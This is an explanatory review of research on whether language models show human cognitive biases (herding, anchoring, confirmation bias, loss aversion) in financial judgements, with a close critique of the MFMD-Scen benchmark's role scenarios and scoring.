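# Herding, anchoring, confirmation bias and loss aversion in language models' financial judgements

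## The four biases and what it means for a model to have one

Herding, anchoring, confirmation bias and loss aversion are patterns of error that psychologists and behavioural economists have documented in people, including investors. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote, and banks have begun to use them for financial work. Researchers therefore ask the models the same kinds of questions that exposed these errors in people. Studies use the word "bias" for three different things, and the findings depend a good deal on which meaning a study uses.

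### The biases in people

Herding means following other people's choices or opinions instead of one's own information. An investor who reads a company's accounts, dislikes them, and buys the shares anyway because everyone at work owns some is herding. Investors who all sell on the same bad news are not necessarily herding, since each may have decided alone. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997), people guessed in turn which of two urns an experimenter was drawing from. Each person saw a private draw and knew the earlier guesses. Once the first few guesses agreed, it was rational to copy them whatever one's own draw suggested, so herding is not always a mistake.

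Anchoring means shifting an estimate towards an initial number that carries no relevant information. Someone who paid $80 for a share may still think it is worth about $80 long after the business has changed. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65.

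Confirmation bias means giving too much weight to evidence for a belief one already holds and too little to evidence against it. A shareholder shows this bias by taking a good quarter as proof of a great company and a bad quarter as a blip. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a long review, describes the best-known experiment, Peter Wason's from 1960. Wason showed people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to find the rule behind them by proposing other triplets. People tended to guess "successive even numbers" and then test only successive even numbers. If the real rule is "numbers increasing in size", every such triplet fits it, so these tests can't show that the guess is wrong.

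Loss aversion means weighing a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. A loss-averse investor might stay in cash because a possible 10 per cent fall matters more to them than an equally likely 12 per cent rise. The idea comes from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 work on prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. Researchers disagree about how loss-averse people are. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 150 studies in which losses count almost twice as much as gains (a ratio of 1.96). It also cites a reanalysis of the same data, co-written by Yechiam, which found a ratio of only 1.07 for bets with equal-sized gains and losses. Whether a model's loss aversion is "human-like" therefore depends on which estimate for humans it is compared with.

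Benchmarks often test these four biases alongside overconfidence, which means overestimating how accurate one's own judgements are. Overconfident investors tend to trade too much. When experimenters asked people for ranges that they were 98 per cent sure contained an unknown quantity, the true value fell outside the range about 30 per cent of the time.

### Two standards of rationality

An answer can only be biased relative to some standard. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) measures preferences against expected utility and beliefs against Bayes' rule, the two standards of traditional economics.

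In expected utility theory, the chooser gives each possible outcome a number for how much it is worth to them, multiplies each number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. The chooser can set the numbers, so a cautious person can turn down a risky bet without violating the theory. But the theory doesn't allow someone to choose differently between the same outcomes because they were described differently. Kahneman and Tversky found that people do this. When participants imagined receiving $1,000 and then choosing between a coin toss for another $1,000 and a sure $500, most took the sure money. When the question had them imagine receiving $2,000 and then choosing between a coin toss that could cost them $1,000 and a sure loss of $500, most took the gamble. In both questions, the gamble leaves you with either $1,000 or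 $2,000, and the safe option leaves you with $1,500. No set of utilities makes someone strictly prefer the safe option in one question and the gamble in the other.

Bayes' rule is a formula for how far new evidence should move a belief. The new odds of a claim are the old odds multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, an investor puts the chance of a takeover at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. The company then cancels its annual investor day, which the investor thinks is three times as likely if talks are under way as if they are not. The odds become 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent.

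If the evidence is equally likely whether or not a belief is true, the multiplier is one and the belief should not change. A random number from a wheel should therefore have no effect. Nickerson reports an argument that much of what passes for confirmation bias comes from neglecting this multiplier, because people check how well the evidence fits the idea they favour but never ask how well it would fit the alternative. For example, a chief executive's upbeat speech fits the theory that the company is in trouble nearly as well as it fits the theory that the company is thriving.

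The two standards correspond to two kinds of test. In a preference task, the model chooses between options ("would you take this bet?"), and in a belief task, it judges what is true or likely ("will earnings rise next year?"). Loss aversion appears in preference tasks, while anchoring and confirmation bias appear mostly in belief tasks. Herding can appear in either, because a person can copy the crowd's purchases or its beliefs.

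Belief tasks are easier to mark than preference tasks because they usually have a right answer. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, illustrate what they call prospect theory bias with a choice between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of winning 200 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 50. They class the sure 100 as the biased answer, since the gamble pays 150 on average. But a cautious chooser can take the 100 without violating expected utility theory, so showing an inconsistency requires a pair of questions like Kahneman and Tversky's. Results also differ between the two kinds of task. Bini and colleagues found that as models became larger or more advanced, their choices grew more human-like while their beliefs grew more rational.

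### Why a model might share these biases, and why it might not

Two causes are often suggested, and the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists both among the root causes. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of human writing. If that writing contains people's errors of judgement, predicting it well means reproducing them.

The biases may also come from human ratings. After pretraining, developers commonly ask people to compare answers, fit a "reward model" to their choices, and train the language model to score well on it. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the raters' own biases end up inside the reward model, and the finished model can reproduce or even amplify them. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) raises a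 related worry that this training rewards agreeing with the user over being right, which would make a model easily swayed by a confident crowd.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) provides some experimental evidence that the biases come more from pretraining than from instruction data (example requests with good responses, which teach a model to follow instructions). The researchers trained each of two pretrained models on each of two sets of instruction data and scored the results on 32 biases. Models that shared pretraining resembled each other more than models that shared instruction data, and the same was true of a second pair of models. The grouping was loose, however. On a scale where 1 means perfectly distinct clusters and 0 means almost none, sorting by pretraining scored 0.104 and sorting by instruction data scored 0.028. Instruction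 data also differs from human ratings, so the experiment does not rule out RLHF as a source of the biases.

Yechiam and Tarabeih found a cruder mechanism, which is copying whatever people in the prompt did. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and added that people had picked 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. That choice isn't evidence that people prefer Tenits, because 28 Tenits are worth more than 26 Tanas. Both models still favoured Tenits in their own choices, and GPT-4o's written answers treated the human choices as a real preference in every run.

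There are also decent reasons to expect the opposite. The training text includes probability textbooks and half a century of papers explaining these mistakes. Bini and colleagues conjecture that larger models, with more data and computing power, get better at finding the statistically correct answer to a belief question.

The human pattern often fails to appear when researchers test for it. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models 30 management decisions, each in a neutral version and a version with a bias-inducing detail. Of the six biases tested, only anchoring shifted the models' answers the way it shifts people's. On loss aversion, confirmation bias, framing (reacting to whether the wording stresses gains or losses) and one other bias, all seven models leaned the opposite way. Each bias was tested with only five decisions, and only the framing reversal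 was statistically reliable. A reversed answer is still irrational, because the added detail should not have changed it.

Knipper and colleagues tested 45 models on eight biases and found that the average rate of bias-consistent answers ranged from 17.8 to 57.3 per cent. This seems to conflict with the previous result, but the two studies measure different things. Knipper and colleagues counted biased answers to individual prompts, without subtracting a baseline from matching neutral prompts.

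### Three findings under one name

Suppose a rumour is going round that a chip maker is about to lose its biggest customer. Someone asks a model whether the rumour is true.

In the simplest case, the prompt contains only the rumour, and the model wrongly answers "False". One wrong answer may just reflect ignorance. But if the model is tested on hundreds of rumours with known answers and keeps rejecting true bad news about companies, it has an *unprompted bias*, a systematic error in its answers when the prompt neither describes nor suggests the bias. Editing the prompt will not help, because there is nothing in it to remove. Fixing the bias requires further training, a correction applied to the model's answers, or a different model.

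If the model switches from "True" to "False" after reading an analyst's note that rates the shares a "buy", this is a *contextual bias*, a shift caused by something in the material the model reads. The fix may be as simple as deleting the rating before the model sees it. But analysts are sometimes well informed, so by Bayes' rule a real rating may deserve some weight. Showing that a model follows ratings blindly therefore takes ratings that are worthless. *Fin-Bias* (2026) uses fake ones, and even GPT-5 sometimes followed them. Anchoring is always contextual, because testing for it requires showing the model a number.

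Finally, a researcher can keep the rumour unchanged and put a *role scenario* before it, a short text telling the model who it is and what has just happened to it. The scenario might say that the model is a small private investor whose friends are all selling. The change in performance on the same claims is the *scenario effect*. *Same Claim, Different Judgment* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measures it with a benchmark called MFMD-Scen.

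This finding is the hardest of the three to interpret. Nickerson distinguishes ordinary confirmation bias, which is unwitting, from the deliberate one-sidedness of an attorney building a case. A model that has just been told it is a crowd-following investor may be closer to the attorney. Its crowd-following answer is appropriate if the user wanted a convincing character, but it is a failure if the user wanted to know whether the chip maker is losing its customer. In that case, the obvious remedy is to keep the character out of the fact-checking step.

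The same model can give very different results depending on which of these a researcher tests. Yechiam and Tarabeih offered GPT-4o a series of coin-toss bets and estimated how heavily it weighed losses relative to gains. With no extra text, the ratio was 1.09, which is barely loss aversion. After the model read the abstract of a meta-analysis that reports strong loss aversion in people, the ratio rose to 1.79. I would not call that pure imitation, because the prompt also told the model to answer using only the information provided, and some of the increase may come from following that instruction.

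Even "no context" must be defined carefully. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) compared three conditions: no earlier message from the user, a neutral earlier message, and one in which the user reasons in a biased way. The neutral message alone raised measured bias in seven of eight models. For the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.350 with no earlier message, 0.436 with the neutral one and 0.401 with the biased one. Without the neutral condition, the rise from 0.350 to 0.401 would have looked like an effect of the user's biased reasoning, when it came from having a conversation at all.

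### Where these judgements matter

The simplest use is claim checking, the task in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, in which a model reads a financial claim and labels it true or false. *Fin-Bias* deals with models that read company material, which may include the human analyst's opinion, and produce an investment rating. Bini and colleagues note that banks and financial technology firms are building generative AI into financial advice and risk assessment. These uses involve preferences as well as beliefs, because advice depends on how much risk a client should take.

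Models also act as traders, at least in simulated markets, where lacking a human bias such as loss aversion can be a defect. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) treats human-like biases as a possible advantage, because a simulated market of perfectly rational traders would be a poor copy of a real one.

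## How a bias is written into a prompt

Researchers use four main designs to test a language model for a human bias. The designs differ in how much of the bias the researcher writes into the prompt, which changes what a positive result means. In some, the model answers a question from a psychology paper, while in others the researcher first tells it that it is an investor who hates losing money.

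### Four designs

The simplest design gives a model a questionnaire written for people. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) uses one that turns an investor's answers into a risk score. With no profile in the prompt, the models' answers were inconsistent and often varied from prompt to prompt. The experimenters then added openings such as "Suppose you are a risk-averse individual" and collected 100 responses per model for each version. All three models' risk scores moved in the intended direction. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model told that it is risk-averse can answer a risk questionnaire by repeating that description. Another problem is that well-known questionnaire items probably appeared in the model's training text.

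A laboratory replay makes the model a participant in an experiment and records what it does. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, offered models coin tosses that would either lose $100 or win an amount that varied between offers. A participant who accepts only when the prize is at least $225 weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, assuming each extra dollar is worth the same to them. In a herding test, the model gets private information, learns what earlier participants chose, and then either follows the crowd or doesn't. To stop models from recalling real companies, Yee and Koh invented assets with names like "Asset X427" and checked that they didn't appear in web searches.

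The inserted-cue design keeps the question the same and changes one detail in the surrounding material. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) attributes the same statement to a textbook, a teacher, a friend, the internet or nobody in particular, and compares how models respond. *Fin-Bias* applies the design to finance by inserting fake analyst ratings. The design works well for studying contextual bias because the prompt doesn't tell the model to be biased.

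The last design is the role scenario, as in MFMD-Scen. The researcher varies the description of the model's role and asks the same questions each time, which have little to do with that description.

### The thirty scenarios in MFMD-Scen

The benchmark's three roles are a retail investor (someone investing their own money), a professional such as a hedge fund manager, and a company owner. Liu and colleagues pair each role with each of five biases (herding, anchoring, confirmation bias, loss aversion and overconfidence) and write two versions of each pairing, for a total of 30 scenarios. The explicit version is meant to state the bias openly, and the implicit version to convey it through the story. Separate sets of scenarios vary the investor's or owner's region, or their ethnicity and faith.

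A PhD student with degrees in financial engineering was mainly responsible for writing the scenarios, and revised them after feedback from professors and other PhD students. The table shows five of the 15 pairs (the grammar slip in the first entry is in the original).

| Role and bias | Explicit version | Implicit version |
|---|---|---|
| Retail investor, herding | An investor "who easy to follow up with others" sees many people online discussing one stock | You profited last year by following friends, and "those same friends are investing in a new company" |
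| Retail investor, loss aversion | An investor "who hates loss, you suffered a loss last week" | You sold at a loss last week, and "the experience still weighs on your mind" |
| Professional, anchoring | A manager "benchmarking assets against historical highs" | A manager who "often benchmarks asset value against historical peaks" |
| Professional, confirmation bias | An analyst with a large position, "already convinced of its long-term strength" | An analyst with a significant position who "strongly believes in its long-term potential" |
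| Company owner, confirmation bias | An owner "managing a stable but mature business" | An owner "overseeing a stable but mature business" |

Liu and colleagues used two prompt templates. The plain one asks the model to "Determine whether the claim is 'True' or 'False'" and then gives the claim. The scenario template adds the sentence "Please take the scenario information into account" before that request and places the scenario above the claim. They ran both templates on 22 models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next word.

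The extra sentence makes the results harder to interpret. A sensible fact-checker would ignore the backstory, since last week's trading loss has no bearing on whether a news claim is true, but the prompt tells the model to use it. Any change in the answers could therefore come from the scenario, the instruction to use it, or both. A third condition, with the instruction and a bland scenario, would help separate them, but the benchmark doesn't have one.

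### How the benchmark scores a scenario

Accuracy would be a poor measure here. Only 23 of the 144 English claims are true, so a model that answered "False" every time would be 84 per cent accurate. Liu and colleagues instead report a separate F1 score for true claims and for false ones. For true claims, F1 combines precision, the share of the model's "True" answers that are right, with recall, the share of the true claims that the model labels "True":

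F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The score is low if either part is low, and the model that always answers "False" gets 0.

Suppose a model answers "True" 20 times without a scenario and is right 12 times. Its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.52 (12 of the 23 true claims), and its true-claim F1 is 0.558. After reading a scenario, it answers "True" only 10 times and is right 8 times. Precision rises to 0.80, but recall falls to 0.35 because the model misses more true claims, and F1 falls by 0.073 to 0.485.

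The paper defines bias as the absolute value of this change, |F1 with scenario − F1 without|. A model that improves therefore gets the same bias score as one that gets worse by the same amount. Claude Sonnet 4.5's true-claim F1 rose by 0.197 when the scenario made it the owner of a company with several major new contracts, and the formula would count this as a bias of 0.197. The paper's tables instead give signed changes, which show whether each model improved or got worse.

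For each scenario, the tables also give two averages over the 22 models. The mean signed change keeps the plus and minus signs, so increases and decreases offset each other. The mean absolute change ignores the signs and averages only the sizes of the changes. For the implicit company-owner confirmation scenario in English, the mean signed change in true-claim F1 is +0.002 but the mean absolute change is 0.089, because individual models moved a fair amount in opposite directions.

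Both averages can miss changed verdicts. If a scenario makes a model recognise five new true claims but miss five it had recognised before, its F1 stays the same although ten verdicts have changed. Detecting this requires counting how many individual answers flip.

### Do the texts contain the biases?

In the company-owner scenarios, the bias is often present only in the label. The confirmation bias scenario mentions only a stable, mature business, with no belief for the owner to defend and no evidence to dismiss. In the herding scenario, the owner sees competitors expanding abroad but doesn't copy them. In the explicit loss aversion text, the owner has reported weak earnings, but nothing indicates how the owner feels about losses.

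The implicit herding text for retail investors has the opposite problem of containing too much. You followed friends into an investment you knew little about and made money, the same friends are now buying something new, and people online are talking about it. The past profit gives you some reason to trust these friends, so following them again isn't clearly irrational. The story also describes you as someone who invests without knowing much, which could lower a model's performance by itself. Unlike the other retail texts, it doesn't identify you as a retail investor, so it differs from the retail loss aversion text in role description as well as bias.

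In several pairs, the explicit and implicit scenarios are nearly identical. The two professional anchoring scenarios both describe a manager who compares prices with past highs. The two company-owner confirmation scenarios differ by one verb, "managing" against "overseeing". Liu and colleagues conclude that implicit scenarios cause larger changes on true claims than explicit ones, but the similarity of these pairs makes it hard to tell what that comparison measures.

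The two scenarios that differ by one verb also serve as an accidental test of how noisy the benchmark is, because the verb should not affect whether a news claim is true. In the English results, Claude 3.5 Haiku's F1 on true claims is 0.099 above its no-scenario score with "managing" and 0.046 below it with "overseeing". Gemini 2.0 Flash moves the other way, from 0.056 below its no-scenario score to 0.077 above it. Across all 22 models, the mean absolute difference between the two wordings is about 0.06, compared with mean absolute changes of 0.073 and 0.089 from adding the scenarios themselves.

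This isn't very surprising with only 23 true claims. In the worked example above, recognising one more of them would raise F1 by 0.03, so you can learn very little from one model's change of about 0.05 under one scenario. The mean signed change is much steadier, at −0.016 for "managing" and +0.002 for "overseeing", because the models' random changes partly cancel out.

A more basic difficulty is that the scenarios don't create the conditions for the biases. One claim in the benchmark is about Sylvester Stallone turning down $100 million to endorse Bud Light. The friends in the herding scenario are buying shares in an unnamed company and have no opinion about Stallone, so the model has no crowd opinion to follow. A share price of $200 can't anchor a numerical estimate when the only possible answers are "True" and "False". Judging a claim also doesn't put any money at risk, so there is no loss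 to avoid.

The scenario can still change the answers, and that change is worth measuring, but it could have several explanations. The model might play a gullible character or an anxious one. It might also take online hype about a stock as a sign that the next thing it reads is misinformation. It would then answer "False" more often because it treats the crowd as unreliable, which is roughly the reverse of herding.

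### Would any preamble do the same?

Role descriptions can affect factual answers even when they have nothing to do with the question. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks with and without a persona. The tasks included TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Some personas gave only an irrelevant detail, either a name ("Your name is Gustavo") or a favourite colour. In the worst cases, performance with these personas fell by almost 30 percentage points. This figure exaggerates the typical effect, because it reflects the worst of 18 irrelevant personas on each task. Still, when performance drops after a role description, the content of the role may not be the cause.

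Describing the person asking can also affect a model's accuracy. In *Who's Asking?* (2025), personas with no connection to the question usually lowered factual accuracy. On a set of biomedical research questions, the largest drop was 55 per cent of the accuracy the model had without a persona. Personas that matched the topic sometimes raised accuracy.

*Persuasion at Play* (2025) is closer to MFMD-Scen's task, since its models judged whether news was true while taking on different demographic identities. Correctness did not differ significantly between the identities. That is mildly reassuring, but comparing one persona with another doesn't show whether having a persona at all made a difference.

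A control persona can test whether a change in a model's choices comes from the bias described in the prompt. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) pairs its risk-seeking persona with unrelated ones, such as a person who is "consistently on time and keeps to schedules". If the punctual persona and the risk-seeking persona both make a model take more risks, the increase can't be attributed to the risk-seeking text. An equivalent control for herding would be a retail investor whose friends have all taken up a hobby unrelated to investing, such as gardening.

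MFMD-Scen has a partial substitute for this. All 30 scenarios come with the same instruction, and most name a role. If herding scenarios lower scores much more than other scenarios for the same role, the instruction can't explain the gap. The comparison is weaker for the implicit retail herding text, which names no role, though the explicit version does name one.

### Does an assigned trait change behaviour?

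Even a well-written description of a trait may fail to produce the behaviour it describes. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, using a simulated year of stock trading. In each simulation, 32 agents running on the same language model traded five real American stocks using 2024 data, either by following price trends or by studying company accounts. Every ten trading days, each agent could switch to the other style. The prompts described strong loss aversion for 16 agents and weak loss aversion for the other 16. Herding and two other traits were assigned in the same way.

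Li and colleagues scored loss aversion by looking at periods when an agent's returns fell but it kept its style. They scored herding as the share of agents already using the other style when an agent switched to it. They then compared every strong-trait agent with every weak-trait agent, 256 pairs in all, and counted how often the strong one scored higher. If there were no real difference, that would happen about half the time.

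Assigning loss aversion worked in all four models, with the agent assigned the strong trait scoring higher in 76 to 84 per cent of pairs. Assigning herding had little or no effect in GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and DeepSeek, where the figure was 54 or 55 per cent, about the same as for GPT-4o-mini agents that had no traits and were sorted at random (54 per cent). Only Qwen showed an effect, at 68 per cent (p = 0.04), but the study ran 16 such tests, so one result at that level could easily be luck. The herding score does seem able to detect herding, because simple rule-based traders programmed to follow the crowd reached 81 per cent.

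The loss aversion result is less impressive because the experiment tests whether the agent follows instructions. The strong version of the prompt includes the instruction "After losses or sharp volatility, postpone major switches and decisions," and the experiment then measures whether the agent postpones switching after its returns fall. The measure is also loose, since earning 1 per cent after earning 3 per cent counts as a fall even though the agent has lost nothing. The weak version isn't neutral either, because it instructs agents to cut losers decisively.

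The herding prompt just as directly told agents to follow "when broad agreement or a dominant narrative appears", but three of the four models still didn't. One likely reason is that the rest of the prompt competed with this instruction by setting the goal of maximising profit and listing the returns of both styles. The score also gives no credit to a herding agent that is already with the majority and stays there.

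Yee and Koh found much stronger effects in simpler tasks. They wrote six investor profiles and tested each in eight experiments, with 100 simulated participants per profile. The profiles describe an outlook without dictating choices. For example, the herding-prone investor values collective wisdom and treats agreement in the crowd as information. In the table, loss aversion is the weight on losses relative to gains, and herding is the rate of following the crowd.

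| Model | Loss aversion, rational profile | Loss aversion, highest with a bias profile | Herding, rational profile | Herding, highest with a bias profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.18 | 2.85 | 56% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.12 | 3.00 | 58% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.90 | 2.60 | 78% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.46 | 2.10 | 54% | 71% |

In the study's headline results, loss aversion rises from 1.12 to 3.00 and herding from 61 to 90 per cent. Both loss aversion figures match those for GPT-4o-mini, the most responsive model. For herding, the 61 per cent seems to be the average starting point across the four models, while the 90 per cent seems to be GPT-4o-mini's maximum. When all four models are averaged throughout, loss aversion rises from roughly 1.4 to 2.6 and herding from roughly 61 to 83 per cent, which are still large effects.

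The study's baseline is also an assigned character, an analytical investor who uses expected values and Bayesian updating. The table therefore compares two characters and doesn't show how far a profile moves a model from its default behaviour. This may not matter much for GPT-4o's loss aversion, since Yechiam and Tarabeih measured it at 1.09 with no extra text. It could matter more for herding. Yee and Koh estimate that purely Bayesian participants would follow the crowd about 30 per cent of the time in experiments like these, and even their "rational" investors herded about twice that often.

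To check that the models weren't just acting out a stereotype, the researchers wrote scenarios in which the stereotyped answer is clearly wrong. In one, 15 of 16 earlier participants have chosen the opposite of what the model's private signal indicates, but the signal is 100 per cent accurate, so the model should trust it. All four models passed at least 85 per cent of the herding checks, which is decent evidence that they weigh the crowd's choices against other information when the conflict is obvious.

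Prompting a model to have a trait can also change behaviour that the prompt doesn't mention. None of the six profiles is about anchoring, but the loss-averse profile raised the correlation between irrelevant starting values and the models' valuations from 0.61 to 0.67. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) tracked which concepts are active inside a model as it chooses between a stock market fund and US government bonds. Prompting for risk aversion made the model more cautious, but it also activated unrelated concepts, which can distort the model's economic reasoning.

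### Saying it and doing it

Asking a model about its personality is a poor way to check whether an assigned trait affects its behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that assigned personas reliably changed how models described themselves, but hardly changed how they behaved in tests of risk-taking and sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please them).

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, looked for the same gap inside four small open models. They used activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. Some patterns came from descriptions of a person, such as one who "seeks thrills and adventure", and others from direct instructions for a card game in which each extra card can bring a gain or a loss. They then gave the models personality questionnaires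 and had them play the card game and a similar game about inflating a balloon.

Patterns built from descriptions of a person changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but changed behaviour in none of 40. Patterns built from instructions for the game changed behaviour in 11 of 16 tests, although most of that effect came from surface cues such as references to larger quantities. The researchers report a similar difference with ordinary prompts. If this carries over to finance, telling a model that it "hates loss" might change how it talks about losses without changing its choices.

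Other tasks give the opposite impression. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), models chose safe or unsafe moves in a game about competing to develop AI. Raising their assigned appetite for risk from the lowest level to the highest increased unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Among 341 human players, appetite for risk measured beforehand had almost no correlation with unsafe play (−0.015). The paper describes a risk persona as a "strong policy prompt", meaning that it works like an order about how to play. A model told to take risks could choose a move marked as unsafe just by matching the label to the instruction.

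The safest course is to test the text describing a trait separately before relying on it. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) used eight personas, from risk-averse to risk-seeking, in a game about foraging among predators. None of the personas mentioned foraging, predators or the game's rewards. Before the main experiment, 400 agents, 50 for each persona, played 120 rounds alone, and the researchers estimated each agent's attitude to risk from its choices.

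Researchers could check a herding scenario in a similar way, by placing it before Anderson and Holt's urn experiment and testing whether the model follows the crowd more often than it does after a neutral story. For claim checking, they could also write two versions of the scenario, one in which the friends believe the claim and one in which they doubt it. A model that herds should answer "True" more often in the first version and "False" more often in the second. If it answers "False" more often in both, the scenario is making it more sceptical rather than making it herd.

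## Herding scenarios and the judgement of true claims

Of the 30 scenarios in MFMD-Scen, the implicit herding story for retail investors has the largest effect in English, Chinese, Greek and Bengali. In this story, friends who once led you into a profitable investment are now buying into a new company. When Liu and colleagues put it before the English claims, the average true-claim F1 of their 22 models fell from 0.489 to 0.305. Scores on false claims hardly changed.

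Liu and colleagues conclude that herd behaviour can limit a model's judgement. But a model would also miss more true claims if it became less likely to answer "True", even if it could still tell true claims from false ones as well as before. The published scores are detailed enough to check which happened.

### Where the claims come from

The claims come from Snopes, an American fact-checking site. Liu and colleagues took the Snopes entries in FinFact, an existing financial dataset, and added Snopes articles from 2024 to September 2025 that matched financial keywords. Annotators cut the 1,788 items to the 502 that concern finance, then kept the 144 that might interest people anywhere in the world. Of these, 121 are false and 23 are true. GPT-4.1 translated the claims into Chinese, Greek and Bengali, and two native speakers of each language checked the results. Human translators then redid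 5 of the Chinese translations, 12 of the Greek and 31 of the Bengali.

Some of the true claims are only loosely related to finance. One is that McDonald's and the K-pop band BTS announced a joint meal for May 2021, and another is that the US government has been funding "toilets in Africa". The prompt contains no evidence, so a model has to rely on what it learned in training and on how plausible the claim sounds.

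Some of the labels are debatable. One claim, which the benchmark labels false, describes a text message from Amazon that tells people they came second or third in a raffle for free AirPods and asks them to click a link. Read literally, the claim could well be true, because it only describes a message, and scammers do send messages like that. The label makes sense as a warning that the prize isn't real, so "False" means something close to "don't fall for this" for at least some of these claims.

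The shortage of true claims comes partly from Snopes. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count in which 29 per cent of Snopes articles, and 11 per cent of those by the fact-checker PolitiFact, reached a verdict of true or mostly true. In MFMD-Scen the share is 16 per cent.

### Effects by bias, role and language

The table gives the average change in true-claim F1 for all 30 scenarios in English.

| Bias in the scenario | Retail, implicit | Retail, explicit | Professional, implicit | Professional, explicit | Owner, implicit | Owner, explicit |
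|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herding | −0.184 | −0.090 | −0.176 | −0.115 | −0.084 | −0.086 |
| Anchoring | −0.138 | −0.087 | +0.011 | −0.003 | −0.121 | −0.090 |
| Overconfidence | −0.061 | −0.041 | −0.079 | −0.072 | −0.099 | −0.046 |
| Loss aversion | −0.026 | −0.032 | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.040 | −0.095 |
| Confirmation bias | +0.007 | −0.035 | +0.020 | −0.027 | +0.002 | −0.016 |

Herding has the largest effect for retail investors and professionals in both versions. It doesn't stand out for company owners, which makes sense because the owner in those texts never copies anyone.

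The retail effect is twice as large in the implicit version as in the explicit one. This is weak evidence against the idea that the models are playing a part, because the explicit text describes an investor who is easily led by others, which should make the part easier to play. However, the two texts also differ in other ways, including length and the profit made last year.

On false claims, the largest change that any of the 30 scenarios made to the average was a rise of 0.020. It came from the same retail herding story that worsened results the most on true claims.

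The other languages give a similar picture for herding:

| | English | Chinese | Greek | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score with no scenario | 0.489 | 0.463 | 0.462 | 0.412 |
| Retail, implicit | −0.184 | −0.216 | −0.209 | −0.211 |
| Retail, explicit | −0.090 | −0.096 | −0.081 | −0.095 |
| Professional, implicit | −0.176 | −0.132 | −0.159 | −0.122 |
| Professional, explicit | −0.115 | −0.095 | −0.117 | −0.105 |
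| Owner, implicit | −0.084 | −0.098 | −0.085 | −0.100 |
| Owner, explicit | −0.086 | −0.070 | −0.083 | −0.065 |

These four replications make it unlikely that the result depends on the English wording, but they aren't independent, because the same models judged translations of the same 144 claims.

The results also weaken the case that crowds have a special effect. Outside English, the implicit anchoring story for retail investors lowers the average by 0.181 to 0.195, nearly as much as the herding story. The anchoring story describes an investor who judges prices by past highs and a share that reached $200 last year, with no mention of friends or online discussion. In the explicit versions, anchoring lowers the average slightly more than herding does in Chinese, Greek and Bengali.

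### Which models moved

In English, 18 of the 22 models scored lower on true claims after the retail herding story. Five fell to zero, recognising none of the true claims: Mistral Small and four versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 (8 billion and 14 billion parameters, each with and without step-by-step reasoning). Scores rose for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (by 0.029), Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.041), Mixtral 8x22B (0.123, from a very low start) and DeepSeek Reasoner (0.133).

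Liu and colleagues observe that larger models are steadier. This is broadly right in English, but size isn't the only factor. DeepSeek Reasoner, the reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2, gained 0.133, while DeepSeek Chat, the non-reasoning version, lost 0.204. Reasoning did not help the Qwen3 models, whose 32-billion-parameter version lost 0.286 with it and 0.251 without.

Strong models that hold steady in English aren't necessarily immune to herding, because their scores can fall in other languages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved slightly in English, but its score fell from 0.667 to 0.357 in Chinese, from 0.653 to 0.231 in Greek and from 0.615 to 0.077 in Bengali. The Bengali drop is among the largest for any model in any language.

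GPT-5 mini accepted the true claim about American aid spending on toilets in Africa when it had no scenario, and under 13 of the 15 scenarios in a set of worked examples that Liu and colleagues published. It rejected the claim when the scenario made it a herding retail investor or an overconfident company owner, although neither scenario has any bearing on American aid spending.

### Regions, identities and human volunteers

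Liu and colleagues also wrote scenarios that place the investor, professional or owner in one of six regions. These had much smaller effects. For retail investors, the average change in true-claim F1 ranged from −0.071 for mainland China to +0.035 for the United States, with Asia Pacific at −0.048 and the United Arab Emirates at −0.054. Mainland China had the lowest figure in all three roles. The researchers suggest that models are less familiar with Asian markets, but the scenarios also differ in content, since the Chinese one is about policy changes and social media sentiment and the American one is about bold market narratives.

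In the scenarios that varied ethnicity and faith, American identities tended to raise scores and Chinese identities tended to lower them. Nearly all the Muslim identities lowered scores for a retail investor and raised them for a company owner. These patterns could matter for fairness if they are real, but the shifts look small. In a supplementary set of ten mostly atheist identities, the average changes were all between −0.03 and +0.05, which is at most one or two true claims per model.

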